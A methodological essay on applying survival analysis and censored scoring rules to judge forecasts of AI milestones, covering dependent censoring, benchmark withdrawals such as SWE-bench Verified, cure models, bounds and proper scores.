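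The reply applies only to the questions in the dataset. A ratio of 1.4 from 200 questions, with an interval that excludes 1, would be good evidence that those forecasts were too slow as a set. An analyst who shortens the forecast for a 201st question by the same factor must believe that its forecasters make the same kind of error on it as on the others. That belief does require a population, in this case of forecasts and forecasters. The belief is easier to defend when the same panel answers similar questions a year later than when the panel or the kind of milestone is new.

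## What must be true of the questions that are still open

Every method in the previous section assumes independent censoring, which means that after a question drops out of the risk set, its milestone is still as likely to arrive as the milestones of similar questions that stayed. This assumption is usually reasonable when observation ends on a date the analyst picked in advance, but it is much harder to defend when somebody closed the question because of how well AI systems were doing on it.

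### Why outcomes alone cannot test the assumption

As before, T is the time at which the milestone arrives and C is the time at which observation stops. Let X stand for everything the model includes about a question, such as its forecast and its field. Censoring is independent if, at every t,

lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t, C ≥ t, X) / Δ = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t, X) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero

The left side is the hazard among questions still under observation, and the right side is the hazard among all questions whose milestones have not yet been reached, including those no longer under observation.

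Whether the condition holds depends on what X contains. Suppose a platform withdraws robotics questions more often than software questions, and robotics milestones also take longer. Censoring is then related to arrival times across the whole set, but it can still be independent of them within each field. If it is, a model that includes the field in X satisfies the condition. Lillelund and colleagues reserve the term "dependent censoring" for cases where something outside the model affects both the arrival time and the censoring time. A benchmark's latest score could easily be such a factor if the model omits it.

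An invented example shows why recorded outcomes cannot establish whether withdrawn milestones arrive at the same rate as those still tracked. A platform opens 100 questions at the same time, each about a different milestone. Ten milestones arrive in the first year, and the platform withdraws 20 of the other questions at the end of that year. Of the 70 milestones still tracked, 14 (20%) arrive in the second year. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival after two years is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which amounts to assuming that 4 of the 20 withdrawn milestones also arrive in the second year. If all 20 do, true survival is 0.56, and if none do, it is 0.76. The platform's records would be identical in all three cases, and having more questions in the same proportions would not narrow the range.

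Tsiatis proved the general result in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975). The paper is about animals exposed to several causes of death, where dying of one cause hides the age at which the animal would have died of another. For milestones, the two "causes" are arrival and withdrawal. Among questions still under observation, the data give the rate at which milestones arrive and the rate at which questions are withdrawn. For any joint distribution of T and C, however strongly related they are, there is a pair of independent times with these two rates as their hazards, and it produces exactly the same observable data. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit perfectly, and Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat a good fit as confirmation of independence.

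One of Tsiatis's examples, with the time unit read as a year, has

P(T > t, C > c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

The true survival function of T is exp(−0.1t), with a median of 6.9 years. But among cases still under observation the hazard is 0.1 + 0.02t, because the event becomes increasingly likely for the cases that stay compared with those that left. An analyst who assumes independence gets exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), whose median is 4.7 years, and more data would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

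*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the theorem no longer applies once covariates are included, for both proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models. The extra information comes from the assumed form of the model, for instance the assumption that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. An analyst with a few dozen milestone events could hardly check that form. Knowing why each question is still open or has disappeared is usually better evidence.

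### Cut-off dates

The safest reason for a question to be open is that data collection stopped on a date fixed in advance, which statisticians call administrative censoring. The date does not depend on any particular milestone, so stopping then does not selectively remove one kind of question.

A single calendar cut-off can still bias the estimate if the questions themselves have changed over the years. When time is measured from each question's opening, the cut-off gives old questions a long follow-up and new ones a short follow-up. Suppose half the questions opened four years ago with a yearly hazard of 0.1, and the other half opened one year ago, about nearer milestones, with a yearly hazard of 0.5. Over four years, 40% of the questions would stay open, but the Kaplan-Meier curve gives 56%, because only the slow questions are followed past the first year. Including the opening date in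 the model corrects this, and so does including the forecast, if forecasters knew which milestones were near. The observed-to-expected ratio already compares each question with its own forecast, so it has this problem only where the forecasts missed the difference in hazard between old and new questions.

Another repair is to follow every question for the same length of time, say three years, and ignore later events. The censoring time C is then constant, so it cannot be related to the event time T. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) study this design for weather services, where a flood forecast may cover exactly the next 168 hours, in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They show that the design still allows valid scoring of full distributions, medians and other quantiles, but not of mean arrival times. A platform that expects to analyse its questions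 this way should therefore ask for medians rather than means. The drawback is that a question cannot be included until it is three years old.

An otherwise harmless cut-off date can also bias the result if the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose accurate forecasts imply 5 events by the end of June and 10 by the end of December, and the analyst reports whichever date gives the higher ratio of observed to expected events. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the reported ratio averages 1.12 instead of 1, even with only two dates to choose from. Someone who decides to study milestone forecasts because several famous milestones have just been reached is making a similar choice, perhaps without noticing. The obvious remedy is to fix the date before seeing the data, and reporting the ratio at several regularly spaced dates is a fair substitute.

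### Questions that enter late

Whenever the clock starts before a question opened, as it did for the Millennium Prize Problems, the analyst has to correct for delayed entry. For benchmarks, omitting the correction can cause a large error. Suppose ten benchmarks were each three years old when someone wrote a question about them. Four of the milestones have been reached, and the ten questions have been open for a total of 16 years, so the rate is 4/16, or 0.25 a year. Counting from each benchmark's release adds 30 years in which no event could have entered the data, because nobody would have written a question about a milestone that had already been reached. The rate drops to 4/46, or 0.09 a year, which makes progress look about a third as fast as it was.

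Correct risk sets do not remove the selection bias that comes from how question writers choose milestones. People write questions about achievements that look neither trivial nor hopeless, and often about ones that have just been in the news. The corrected estimate would describe all unsolved benchmarks of a given age only if those with questions had the same hazard as those without, which seems unlikely. The estimate describes the milestones people chose to ask about, and it is still valid to compare the outcomes of those questions with their forecasts.

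### Questions withdrawn before an answer

SWE-bench Verified, the coding test on which forecasters overestimated progress in 2025, shows how closely a withdrawal can be tied to a milestone. OpenAI published the set of 500 programming problems in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

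OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, software engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. Second, every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or specific wording for some problems, a sign that it had been trained on them.

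Suppose a forecasting question had asked when a model would score 90%. An analyst who censors it in February 2026 assumes that it then had the same prospects as other open questions with similar forecasts. That assumption is doubtful. The question's prospects may have been better, because developers usually abandon a test when scores are high, which is also when models are likely to reach the next threshold. They may also have been worse, because about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Models might then never gain the last few points, or might gain them only from memorised answers. This ceiling was not firm, however, since GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

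Where developers drop benchmarks mainly because models have nearly solved them, the first effect should dominate. Censoring then removes milestones shortly before they arrive, and the remaining questions make progress look too slow. It also biases the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected count stops growing at the withdrawal, and O − E still averages zero only if the people who end observation know nothing about the arrival time beyond what the forecast already contained. That condition fails here, because people who have just seen a score of 80.9% know much more about the arrival time than a forecaster did in 2024.

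The best fix is to keep following the benchmark, because others may still run it after one company stops reporting scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it describes Epoch's own runs on 484 of the problems and lists changes to the method up to March 2026, one of which raised scores noticeably. An analyst could use Epoch's results to continue the question, after deciding whether a 90% score should count if it is partly due to memorised answers. If no measurements exist after the withdrawal, the last score is still worth recording because it shows how close models were to the milestone.

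### Milestones that have arrived but still look open

A platform records a milestone some time after it happens, so at any cut-off a few milestones have already happened while their questions still look open. These milestones count toward the expected events but not the observed ones. If 12 milestones happen each year and each takes three months to record, three will be missing at the cut-off. That is a quarter of the total after one year of observation but only a sixteenth after four years, so the bias is worst in datasets that cover a short period.

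Disputes can keep a question open much longer than ordinary paperwork does. Under a strict reading of the Clay Institute's conditions, a question about the Riemann hypothesis would stay open for at least two years after the proof. Some questions on Metaculus are also overdue for resolution.

The analyst can remove most of the problem by dating each event by when the achievement happened and setting the cut-off some months before data collection, so that late records have time to come in. An analyst working in December 2026, for example, might count only events up to June. If the date is uncertain, Chen's likelihood for interval censoring uses S(a) − S(b), the probability that the event fell between a and b. If there is a dispute about whether the milestone has been reached, it is more honest to run the analysis under both readings than to count the milestone as not reached because a platform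 has not resolved the question.

### Milestones that may never arrive

A question about a proof of some conjecture will never resolve "yes" if the conjecture is false. Medicine has a similar problem with patients who will never relapse, and statisticians handle it with cure models, so called because such patients count as cured. In the version that Chen describes,

S(t) = ω + (1 − ω) S₀(t)

where ω is the probability that the event never happens and S₀ is the survival function for the cases in which it does.

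Such milestones do not by themselves violate independent censoring, and the Kaplan-Meier curve remains correct for the period it covers. Extending the curve beyond that period can mislead. In the five-question example, survival was 0.4 when observation ended after four years. If the remaining milestones are impossible, survival will still be 0.4 after twenty years, but under the constant hazard of 0.21 a year fitted earlier, it would be about 0.02. The four years of data are consistent with both possibilities. To estimate ω, an analyst needs either follow-up long enough for the curve to level off visibly or a strong assumption about the shape of S₀.

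Forecasts can also include the chance that a milestone never happens, and the analyst needs to keep it in the calculation. If a forecast gives a milestone an 80% chance of ever happening and a median of four years if it does, the cumulative hazard at four years is −ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.51. An analyst who treats four years as the plain median uses ln 2 = 0.69 instead, which makes the expected count more than a third too high. The forecasts then look too optimistic because of the analyst's mistake.

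### Events that block a milestone

A government might halt the development of some kind of AI system, or the only laboratory working on a problem might close. In survival analysis these are competing risks, events that prevent the one under study. Many analysts treat them as censoring. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, discusses this practice using a cancer study in which some patients die of heart disease. Treating those deaths as censoring is not safe if the two diseases share risk factors that the model omits. A halt to AI development would raise the same problem, since governments are more likely to intervene when worrying milestones look close.

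There is a prior choice to make about what the analysis should estimate. Suppose milestones of some kind arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a permanent halt comes at a rate of 0.05 a year. The probability that the milestone arrives within ten years is

∫₀¹⁰ 0.2 · exp(−0.25u) du = 0.73

This quantity is the cumulative incidence, which allows for the chance that a halt comes first. Treating halts as censoring gives 1 − exp(−2) = 0.86, the probability in a hypothetical world without halts. That figure is correct only if the two events are independent.

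Most forecasting questions are about what will actually happen, so a forecaster who gives 73% has, or should have, already allowed for a halt in AI development. The analyst should therefore keep such a question in the data after a halt, as a milestone that has not arrived, and keep adding its expected events. Censoring it at the halt would remove a risk that the forecast was supposed to cover. Censoring is appropriate when the question is conditional on development continuing. Either way, a general halt would be a single event, even though it would stop hundreds of milestones at once.

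### What each mechanism does to the estimate

| Why the question is open or lost | How milestones appear if the analyst ignores it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off fixed in advance | No distortion, if old and new questions are alike | Record every opening date |
| Newer questions concern nearer milestones | Too slow at later question ages | Model the opening date or forecast, or follow all questions equally long |
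| Analyst picks the cut-off after a burst of results | Too fast | Fix the date first |
| Question opened after the clock started | Too slow | Begin its risk time at opening; the choice of milestones remains |
| Withdrawal because models had nearly succeeded | Too slow | Keep measuring; otherwise use the last score, and bounds |
| Withdrawal because the test was faulty or hopeless | Too fast | The same |
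| Late or disputed resolution | Too slow | Use the achievement's date and an earlier cut-off; try both readings |
| Milestone may never arrive | Too fast in the long run | Cure model, or forecasts that include "never" |
| Analyst censors at a halt in development | Too fast for the actual world | Keep the question in, or estimate cumulative incidence |

Real datasets will usually contain several of these at once. Nothing guarantees that a bias towards "too slow" will cancel one towards "too fast".

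### Bounds for the missing outcomes

An analyst who cannot find out what happened to the withdrawn questions can still calculate how much they might matter. In a hypothetical set of questions, forecasts implied 10 events, including the hazard of three withdrawn questions up to the day each closed, and 8 events occurred. Without any adjustment, the ratio of observed to expected events is 8/10 = 0.80.

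The ratio is highest if all three milestones arrived at the moment of withdrawal. This adds three events and no further expected ones, so the ratio is 11/10 = 1.10. The ratio is lowest if none of them had arrived by the cut-off. The three questions then add expected events for the rest of the period, say 1.5 in total, so the ratio is 8/11.5 = 0.70.

Forecasts that looked 20% too fast might therefore have been slightly too slow. But the ratio can pass 1 only if the milestones in all three withdrawn questions arrived early enough to add less than one expected event between them. With only three questions, the analyst can read about each one to judge whether that is believable. The bounds also leave out uncertainty from chance. Exact Poisson limits run from 0.30 at the low extreme to 1.97 at the high one, so in this example the small number of events is a bigger problem than the three withdrawals.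 With 80 events and 30 withdrawals instead of 8 and 3, the bounds would be just as wide, but the uncertainty from chance would shrink by about two thirds.

Survival curves have bounds of the same kind, named after Peterson, who published them in 1976. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, state them in one line:

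P(Y ≤ t, δ = 1) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t)

The lower bound counts only observed events, and the upper bound assumes that every censored case had its event immediately after censoring. These bounds tend to be wide. Willems and colleagues narrow them by requiring a regression model to satisfy the bounds for all covariate values together, which limits the possible values of a Cox coefficient without assuming anything about censoring.

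The five-question example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose again that the platform withdrew the question with the 4-year median after 2.5 years. If its milestone arrived before the one with the 8-year median, the estimated hazard ratio per doubling of the forecast is 0.25. If it had not arrived by year 4, the ratio is 0.47, as before. Standard software, which assumes independent censoring, gives 0.32. One question's unknown outcome can change the estimated association between forecasts and arrival times from strong to moderate, though in all three cases longer forecasts go with later arrivals.

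*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) also derives bounds for a forecast score, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gave 90% to a milestone whose outcome is unknown has a score of either 0.01 or 0.81, while one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Comparisons between forecasters are less uncertain than their separate scores suggest, because both face the same outcome. If a rival said 80%, the first forecaster's score minus the rival's is either −0.03 or 0.17, whereas combining their separate ranges would allow anything from −0.63 to 0.77. Even so, when Komiyama and Matsuda compared survival models on three real datasets, the usual ranking held only in the dataset with little censoring.

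### Less extreme assumptions

Bounds allow for the worst case, which may be absurd. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting makes the milder assumption that the analyst has measured whatever drives the withdrawals. *Model selection for survival individualized treatment rules using the jackknife estimator* describes the method as giving zero weight to censored cases and extra weight to uncensored cases that resemble them.

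Suppose 20 benchmarks have scores close to their thresholds and 80 do not. Developers withdraw 5 of the close benchmarks and none of the distant ones. Over the next year, 9 of the 15 remaining close benchmarks reach their thresholds, along with 8 of the 80 distant ones. The raw share is 17 out of 95, or 17.9%. Each remaining close benchmark had a 15/20 chance of staying, so it gets a weight of 20/15. The weighted share is (9 × 20/15 + 8) / 100, or 20%.

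*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises researchers to look for variables that predict dropout and then check whether they also predict the event. For AI questions, the last benchmark score is an obvious candidate. But if developers withdraw every benchmark that gets close to the milestone, no similar ones remain that can be given extra weight in their place. If only one in twenty remains, it has to count for all twenty, and the estimate depends heavily on its outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* (Su, Seaman and Yiu, 2022) notes this instability, and also that nobody can verify the assumption behind the weights.

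When the assumption fails, a larger sample can make an interval less likely to contain the true score. Komiyama and Matsuda simulated dependent censoring and corrected for it with ordinary weights. In one scenario, with 30% of cases censored before the horizon, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score in 64% of runs with 250 cases but only 12% of runs with 1,000. Coverage fell because the larger sample narrowed the interval while the bias stayed almost the same.

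A copula model replaces the assumption of independence with an assumed strength of dependence. A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions, here those of T and C, into a joint one. According to *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025), Zheng and Klein showed in 1995 that assuming a copula partly solves Tsiatis's problem. Analysts commonly express the strength of dependence as Kendall's tau, which is 0 when the two times are independent and 1 when they always rank cases in the same order. *The C-index illusion* (2026) recalculates its results on a dataset of hard-drive failures for values of tau from 0 to 0.75, because no test could show which value was right.

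Under the popular Clayton copula, a case censored at some moment has, from then on, 1 + 2τ/(1 − τ) times the hazard of cases that stayed under observation past that moment. We can apply this roughly to the example with 8 events and three withdrawals by assuming that each withdrawn question had 0.5 expected events left and that milestones on the questions that stayed came at 0.8 times the forecast rate, and by using average outcomes in place of the unknown ones.

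| Kendall's tau | Hazard of withdrawn questions relative to those that stayed | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1.03 |

The ratio reaches 1 when milestones on the withdrawn questions arrive just over five times as fast as the others. An analyst can judge whether that is plausible by looking at the benchmarks themselves. It is plausible if models were gaining several points a month on a test and were two points short of the milestone, but not if the test closed because its funding ran out.

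The strength of dependence varies by field, but its effects can be large. Lillelund and colleagues trained Cox models on simulated data, changing only the censoring. In most scenarios, about 70% to 75% of cases were censored. As the dependence (tau) rose to 0.75, the models' true Brier score, averaged over time, worsened from 0.090 to 0.245, while the share of pairs the models ranked correctly fell only from 63% to 61%. If milestone data behave similarly, informative withdrawals will distort estimates of the overall pace more than estimates of which milestones come first.

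Delhelle, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2026) try to estimate the dependence instead of assuming it. Their model, in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates*, combines a copula for withdrawals, a separate term for the harmless cut-off and a probability that the event never happens. These are three of the mechanisms that affect milestone questions, so the model suits the problem well in principle. It avoids Tsiatis's result by assuming particular families for the copula and for the distributions of both times. Even without covariates, a version with Weibull distributions has six parameters, and the example above has only eight events.

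## Simulations of what happens when open questions are dropped

Studying only the questions that have an answer can give a wrong result, even if the analyst fixes the cut-off in advance and no questions are withdrawn. The data then include events that happened before their deadlines but omit those still pending. Lehmann calls this error surprisingly-early bias. Simulations are a good way to study it because their author knows the true probabilities and can tell a forecaster's mistake from an analyst's.

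### A perfect forecaster who looks too cautious

Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with a random deadline and a date drawn from a normal distribution with random parameters. A forecaster who knew each event's exact distribution gave the probability, on day zero, that it would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checked the forecaster's calibration (whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time) at ten evenly spaced cut-offs, using only the answers available at each. At the first nine cut-offs, events happened more often than the forecasts implied. Forecasts and frequencies agreed only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

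This happens because a question like "Will it happen by 2035?" can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point about a Moon landing before 2030, a question that "can only resolve positive early".

Suppose forecasters correctly give 50% to each of 200 events. For 100 of them the deadline has passed, and 50 happened. The other 100 have a ten-year deadline, and two years have passed. With a constant hazard, about 13 of these have happened and 87 are still open. An analyst who drops the open questions finds 63 events among 113 forecasts of 50%, a frequency of 56%, so the forecasters look too cautious even though their probabilities were correct.

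Dropping open questions can also hide overconfidence. If the true chance had been 45%, about 45 of the first hundred and 11 of the second would have happened. That is 56 out of 111, or about 50%, so the forecasters would look perfectly calibrated.

The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve early only as "no". A question about whether a conjecture will stay unproved until 2030 has the same structure. Most milestone questions instead ask whether something will happen. Their early resolutions are mostly "yes", so dropping the open questions will usually make AI progress look faster than forecast.

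### Thirty-five events on Metaculus

To measure the bias in practice, Lehmann collected all the resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in August 2024. The data included 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had resolved early, with deadlines after the collection date. Including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points.

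Lehmann reports that the shift is statistically significant, but adding the 35 questions could only raise the frequency, because all 35 events had happened. The size of the shift is more informative. It is nearly as large as the share of questions that caused it. Some of those questions also had close deadlines. One asked whether the United States would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025, a deadline only five months away.

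A set of AI milestones would usually contain a much larger share of questions with long deadlines than Metaculus as a whole. Suppose 60 questions have passed their deadlines, with 18 milestones reached, and another 40 have later deadlines, with 10 already reached. Milestones were reached in 30% of the first 60 questions but in 40% of all 70 resolved questions.

Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters have run into the same problem. They often ask a system to forecast past questions whose outcomes the researchers already know. Paleka and colleagues found that questions resolved before their deadlines made up at least 3.8% of one such dataset and at least 10% of another. Selecting questions with known outcomes can also reveal the answers. In their analogy, if a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer, it must be "yes".

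The bias can return even after an analyst has removed every such question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) drops the same number of events, 35, from Metaculus data with the same cut-off, and then warns against sorting the rest by how long they took. For example, if 100 events each have a correct 50% forecast, a constant hazard and a ten-year deadline that has passed, about 29 happen in the first five years and 21 in the next five. The event frequency is then 100% among "fast" questions, which resolved within five years, and 30% among "slow" ones, so the forecasts look far too low for the fast group and far too high for the slow group. An analyst who wants to compare short-range with long-range forecasts should sort by something known on the day of the forecast, such as the deadline or the forecast median.

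### Which forecasters benefit when open cases disappear

Dropping open questions also changes which forecaster appears best. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. Each time was the sum of three random waits, which averaged three, two and one months, in that order. Of their five forecasters, one knew only the overall distribution of failure times, a second knew how long the first wait had been, and a third knew the first two waits. All three used what they knew correctly. The other two also knew the first two waits but misjudged the average length of the last, which one put at half a month and the other at three months.

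After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Taggart and colleagues scored only the forecasts for these products, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who predicted failures too early scored 0.237, better than the 0.315 of the best-informed forecaster, who made no errors.

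For example, suppose the first two waits together took three months. The last wait averages one month, but a product that failed by month four must have had a last wait of less than a month. Among such products, the last wait averages only 0.42 months, which is closer to the early forecaster's half month than to the correct answer of one month.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, worked out which forecasts score best when open cases are dropped. They considered the squared error of a probability that the event happens by time t, in data that keep early events but drop cases whose observation stopped before t. If a case's planned observation runs past t, the best forecast is still the true probability. If it ends before t, the best forecast is 100%, because only cases where the event happened remain in the data. A forecaster seeking the best score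 would therefore give 100% to every milestone whose deadline falls after its planned observation ends.

Kvamme and Borgan predicted when customers would cancel a music-streaming subscription, using one model that ignored customers with unknown outcomes and another that accounted for them. The first model scored better at longer times on a common measure that uses inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. The second scored better when they counted each customer only at times within that customer's planned observation period.

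### Scores that include open questions

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Such a rule can include open questions if the analyst treats the forecast in the same way as the outcome and ignores the details of both after the cut-off. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, so that F = 1 − S, and let f be its density. For an event at time t and a cut-off τ, Taggart and colleagues give the threshold-weighted CRPS as

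twCRPS(F, t) = ∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is the squared difference between this term and the forecast probability F(s), integrated over time up to the cut-off, and is in units of time. For an open question the term is 0 throughout, so the score is the integral of F(s)².

The censored logarithmic score is

−ln f(t) if t < τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if t ≥ τ

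Apart from the minus sign, these are the two terms of the likelihood used earlier to fit a constant hazard to the five invented questions.

In the simulation, the threshold-weighted score puts the best-informed forecaster back in first place.

| Forecaster | CRPS, failed products only, 4 months | twCRPS, all products, 6 months | twCRPS, all products, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall distribution | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
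| Knows the first wait | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knows the first two waits | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Same, but predicts too early | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Same, but predicts too late | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the columns cover different periods. The censored logarithmic score also ranks the best-informed forecaster first. After six months, that forecaster scores 0.546 and the early forecaster scores 0.711.

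A score with a cut-off measures accuracy only up to that point, so forecasters with different faults can change rank as more time passes. In the last column, the forecaster who predicts too late beats the one who knows only the first wait at six months, but the order is reversed at twelve. Similarly, someone who does well on AI milestones over two years may do badly over ten.

The score's integral must stop at the cut-off for resolved questions as well as open ones. An earlier proposal, the survival-CRPS, stops it there for open questions but not for resolved ones. A forecaster is then penalised for probability placed after the cut-off when the event comes early, but gets no credit for it when the event is still pending. This again favours forecasts of early dates. With a cut-off at two months, the survival-CRPS gave the early forecaster 0.005 and the best-informed one 0.007, where lower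 is better.

### Scoring the Metaculus question on general AI

Both scores can be calculated for the still-open question of when the first general AI system will appear. Metaculus's forecast in early 2025 put a 25% probability on its appearing before 10 October 2026. Suppose time is measured from 1 January 2025 and the data stop on that October date, about 1.77 years later. The censored logarithmic score is −ln 0.75 = 0.288. The threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how the 25% was spread over the period. It is 0.040 years, or 14 days, with a constant hazard and about 13 days with an even spread.

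The table adds two hypothetical forecasters, who gave 10% and 50% for the same date. The last two columns show what each forecaster would average over many similar questions if the 25% were correct.

| Probability by October 2026 | twCRPS, question open | Log score, question open | Average log score, all questions | Average log score, reached milestones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 days | 0.105 | 0.80 | 2.87 |
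| 25% | 14 days | 0.288 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 64 days | 0.693 | 0.84 | 1.27 |

Because the event has not happened, the most cautious forecaster rightly scores best on this one question, and someone who had said "never" would have a perfect score so far. The correct forecast scores best only on average, over questions that include some reached milestones. If the analyst drops the open questions, the boldest forecaster scores best by a wide margin.

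The analyst must also score the old forecast, not the current one. During 2026 the lower quartile shown on Metaculus moved to 26 March 2028. The newer curve reflects that the milestone had not arrived, so its lower quartile is no longer a prediction about 2025 or most of 2026.

None of this tests the median of April 2030 or the upper quartile of April 2038. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based on censored data can distinguish two forecasts that differ only after the observed period.

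### Medians can be scored, but mean dates cannot

Many surveys ask for a single date instead of a distribution. If that date is a median, the analyst can cap both the forecast and the outcome at the cut-off, replacing any later date with the cut-off itself, and use the distance between them as the penalty. This works because the median of the capped dates is the original median, capped in the same way. The same method works for any other quantile, but with different penalties for forecasts that are too early and too late.

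In the five-question example, the forecast medians were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years. The first, second and fourth milestones arrived after 2, 1.5 and 3 years, and the other two were still open at 4 years. With forecasts and arrival times capped at 4 years, the errors are 1, 0.5, 0, 1 and 0 years, an average of 0.5. Halving all the medians would raise the average to 1.0. An analyst who averages the uncapped errors on only the three resolved questions gets the opposite ranking, with 2.2 years for the original forecasts and 1.0 for the halved ones.

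A forecast's mean depends on how far away the late dates are, which nobody can observe before they come. For example, with a cut-off at 4 years, one forecast might spread its probability evenly over six years, while another is identical for the first four years but puts the remaining third of its probability at year 7. Both medians are 3 years, but the means are 3.0 and 3.7. Any outcome recorded by year 4 has the same probability under both forecasts, so no score computed at the cut-off can give both forecasters an incentive to report their true means. Taggart and colleagues prove this in general, and it holds even when both means fall before the cut-off, as they do here.

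A quantile score can be fair but uninformative. When Taggart and colleagues scored 90th percentiles with a six-month cut-off, two of their forecasters had the same capped value in about 97% of cases. The forecaster with more information did slightly better, but it took 500,000 cases to show a significant difference; 10,000 were too few. For AI milestones, where many upper quartiles lie in the 2030s or later, the lower quartile is likely to be the most useful date to score in the next few years.

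### Questions that open on different days

Taggart and colleagues assume the same fixed horizon for every forecast, measured from its start. On a forecasting platform with a cut-off in December 2026, a question opened in December 2020 is observed for six years and one opened in December 2025 for one year. Using a common horizon would therefore mean discarding data, as with the three-year follow-up discussed earlier.

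Jonkers and colleagues show that questions do not need a common horizon. Each question can have its own τ in the formulas above, and the score remains proper, if the analyst knows when observation of each question will end, as with a fixed calendar cut-off and recorded opening dates. Independent censoring then holds if the model includes the opening date and nobody withdraws questions.

When horizons are unequal, the average CRPS mostly reflects performance on old questions. A question observed for six years can add up to six years to the total, while a one-year-old question can add at most one. Dividing each score by the planned length of observation gives the questions more equal weight. Dividing by the time until the question resolved would not be safe, because the weights would then depend on the outcomes. Metaculus likewise fixes the weight of each day in advance when it averages scores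 over a question's life.

If questions close at unpredictable times, the analyst also has to estimate how likely each was to stay under observation. Using the forecaster's own curve for this estimate lets the forecast affect its own score. Jonkers and colleagues tested five scores whose weights came from the forecast under evaluation. In one of their four simulated settings, where the rival forecasts were built to exploit such weights, three of the five scores ranked the true distribution last among five candidates. Their own scores, which take the weights from the censoring process alone, ranked it first in all four settings.

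### Filtering by deadline or modelling the censoring

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose deadlines fall before the cut-off. The selection must use the deadline, not the resolution date. One of the datasets that Paleka and colleagues examined instead took questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, so it included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Kvamme and Borgan's score, which counts a case only within its planned observation period, is a finer version of the filter. A forecaster who gave probabilities for one, three and ten years can be scored on the first two after three years.

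A filter has the great advantage of requiring no assumption about the shape of a forecast. It does assume that the deadlines were set in advance, and that questions were not withdrawn for reasons connected with their outcomes. The share of events it removes depends on the data. Lehmann had to discard only 35 of 2,018 events. In a hypothetical set of 200 milestone questions, 40 are past their deadlines, with 12 milestones reached, and 160 have later deadlines, with 30 reached. The filter would remove 30 of the 42 events, and much of the precision with them. It would also leave only the short-range forecasts, which may be better or worse than forecasts for 2040.

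The alternative is to keep every question and model the censoring, either with the scores above or with the observed-to-expected ratio. This uses all 42 events, as well as the time that the open questions have gone without an event. But the analyst needs to know how much probability each forecast placed before the cut-off, which a single deadline doesn't provide.

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 60% chance of arriving within 15 years, and an analyst checks the results after one year. If the hazard is constant, about 5.9 milestones should have arrived. If it rises in proportion to time, the expected number is 0.4. Three arrivals would be about half the number expected under the constant hazard and about seven times the number expected under the rising one. Whether milestones seem to be arriving slower or faster than forecast would therefore depend almost entirely on the shape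 of the hazard, which the forecasters never stated.

A constant hazard is a reasonable guess for some events. Lehmann discusses 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 an earthquake sequence with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck an area where the 30-year probability of such large earthquakes was below 10%. Lehmann suggests assuming the same risk every year, which brings the probability for the first 11 years to less than 4%. A constant hazard is harder to justify for AI milestones, because many forecasters expect progress to speed up or to reach a threshold around a certain date.

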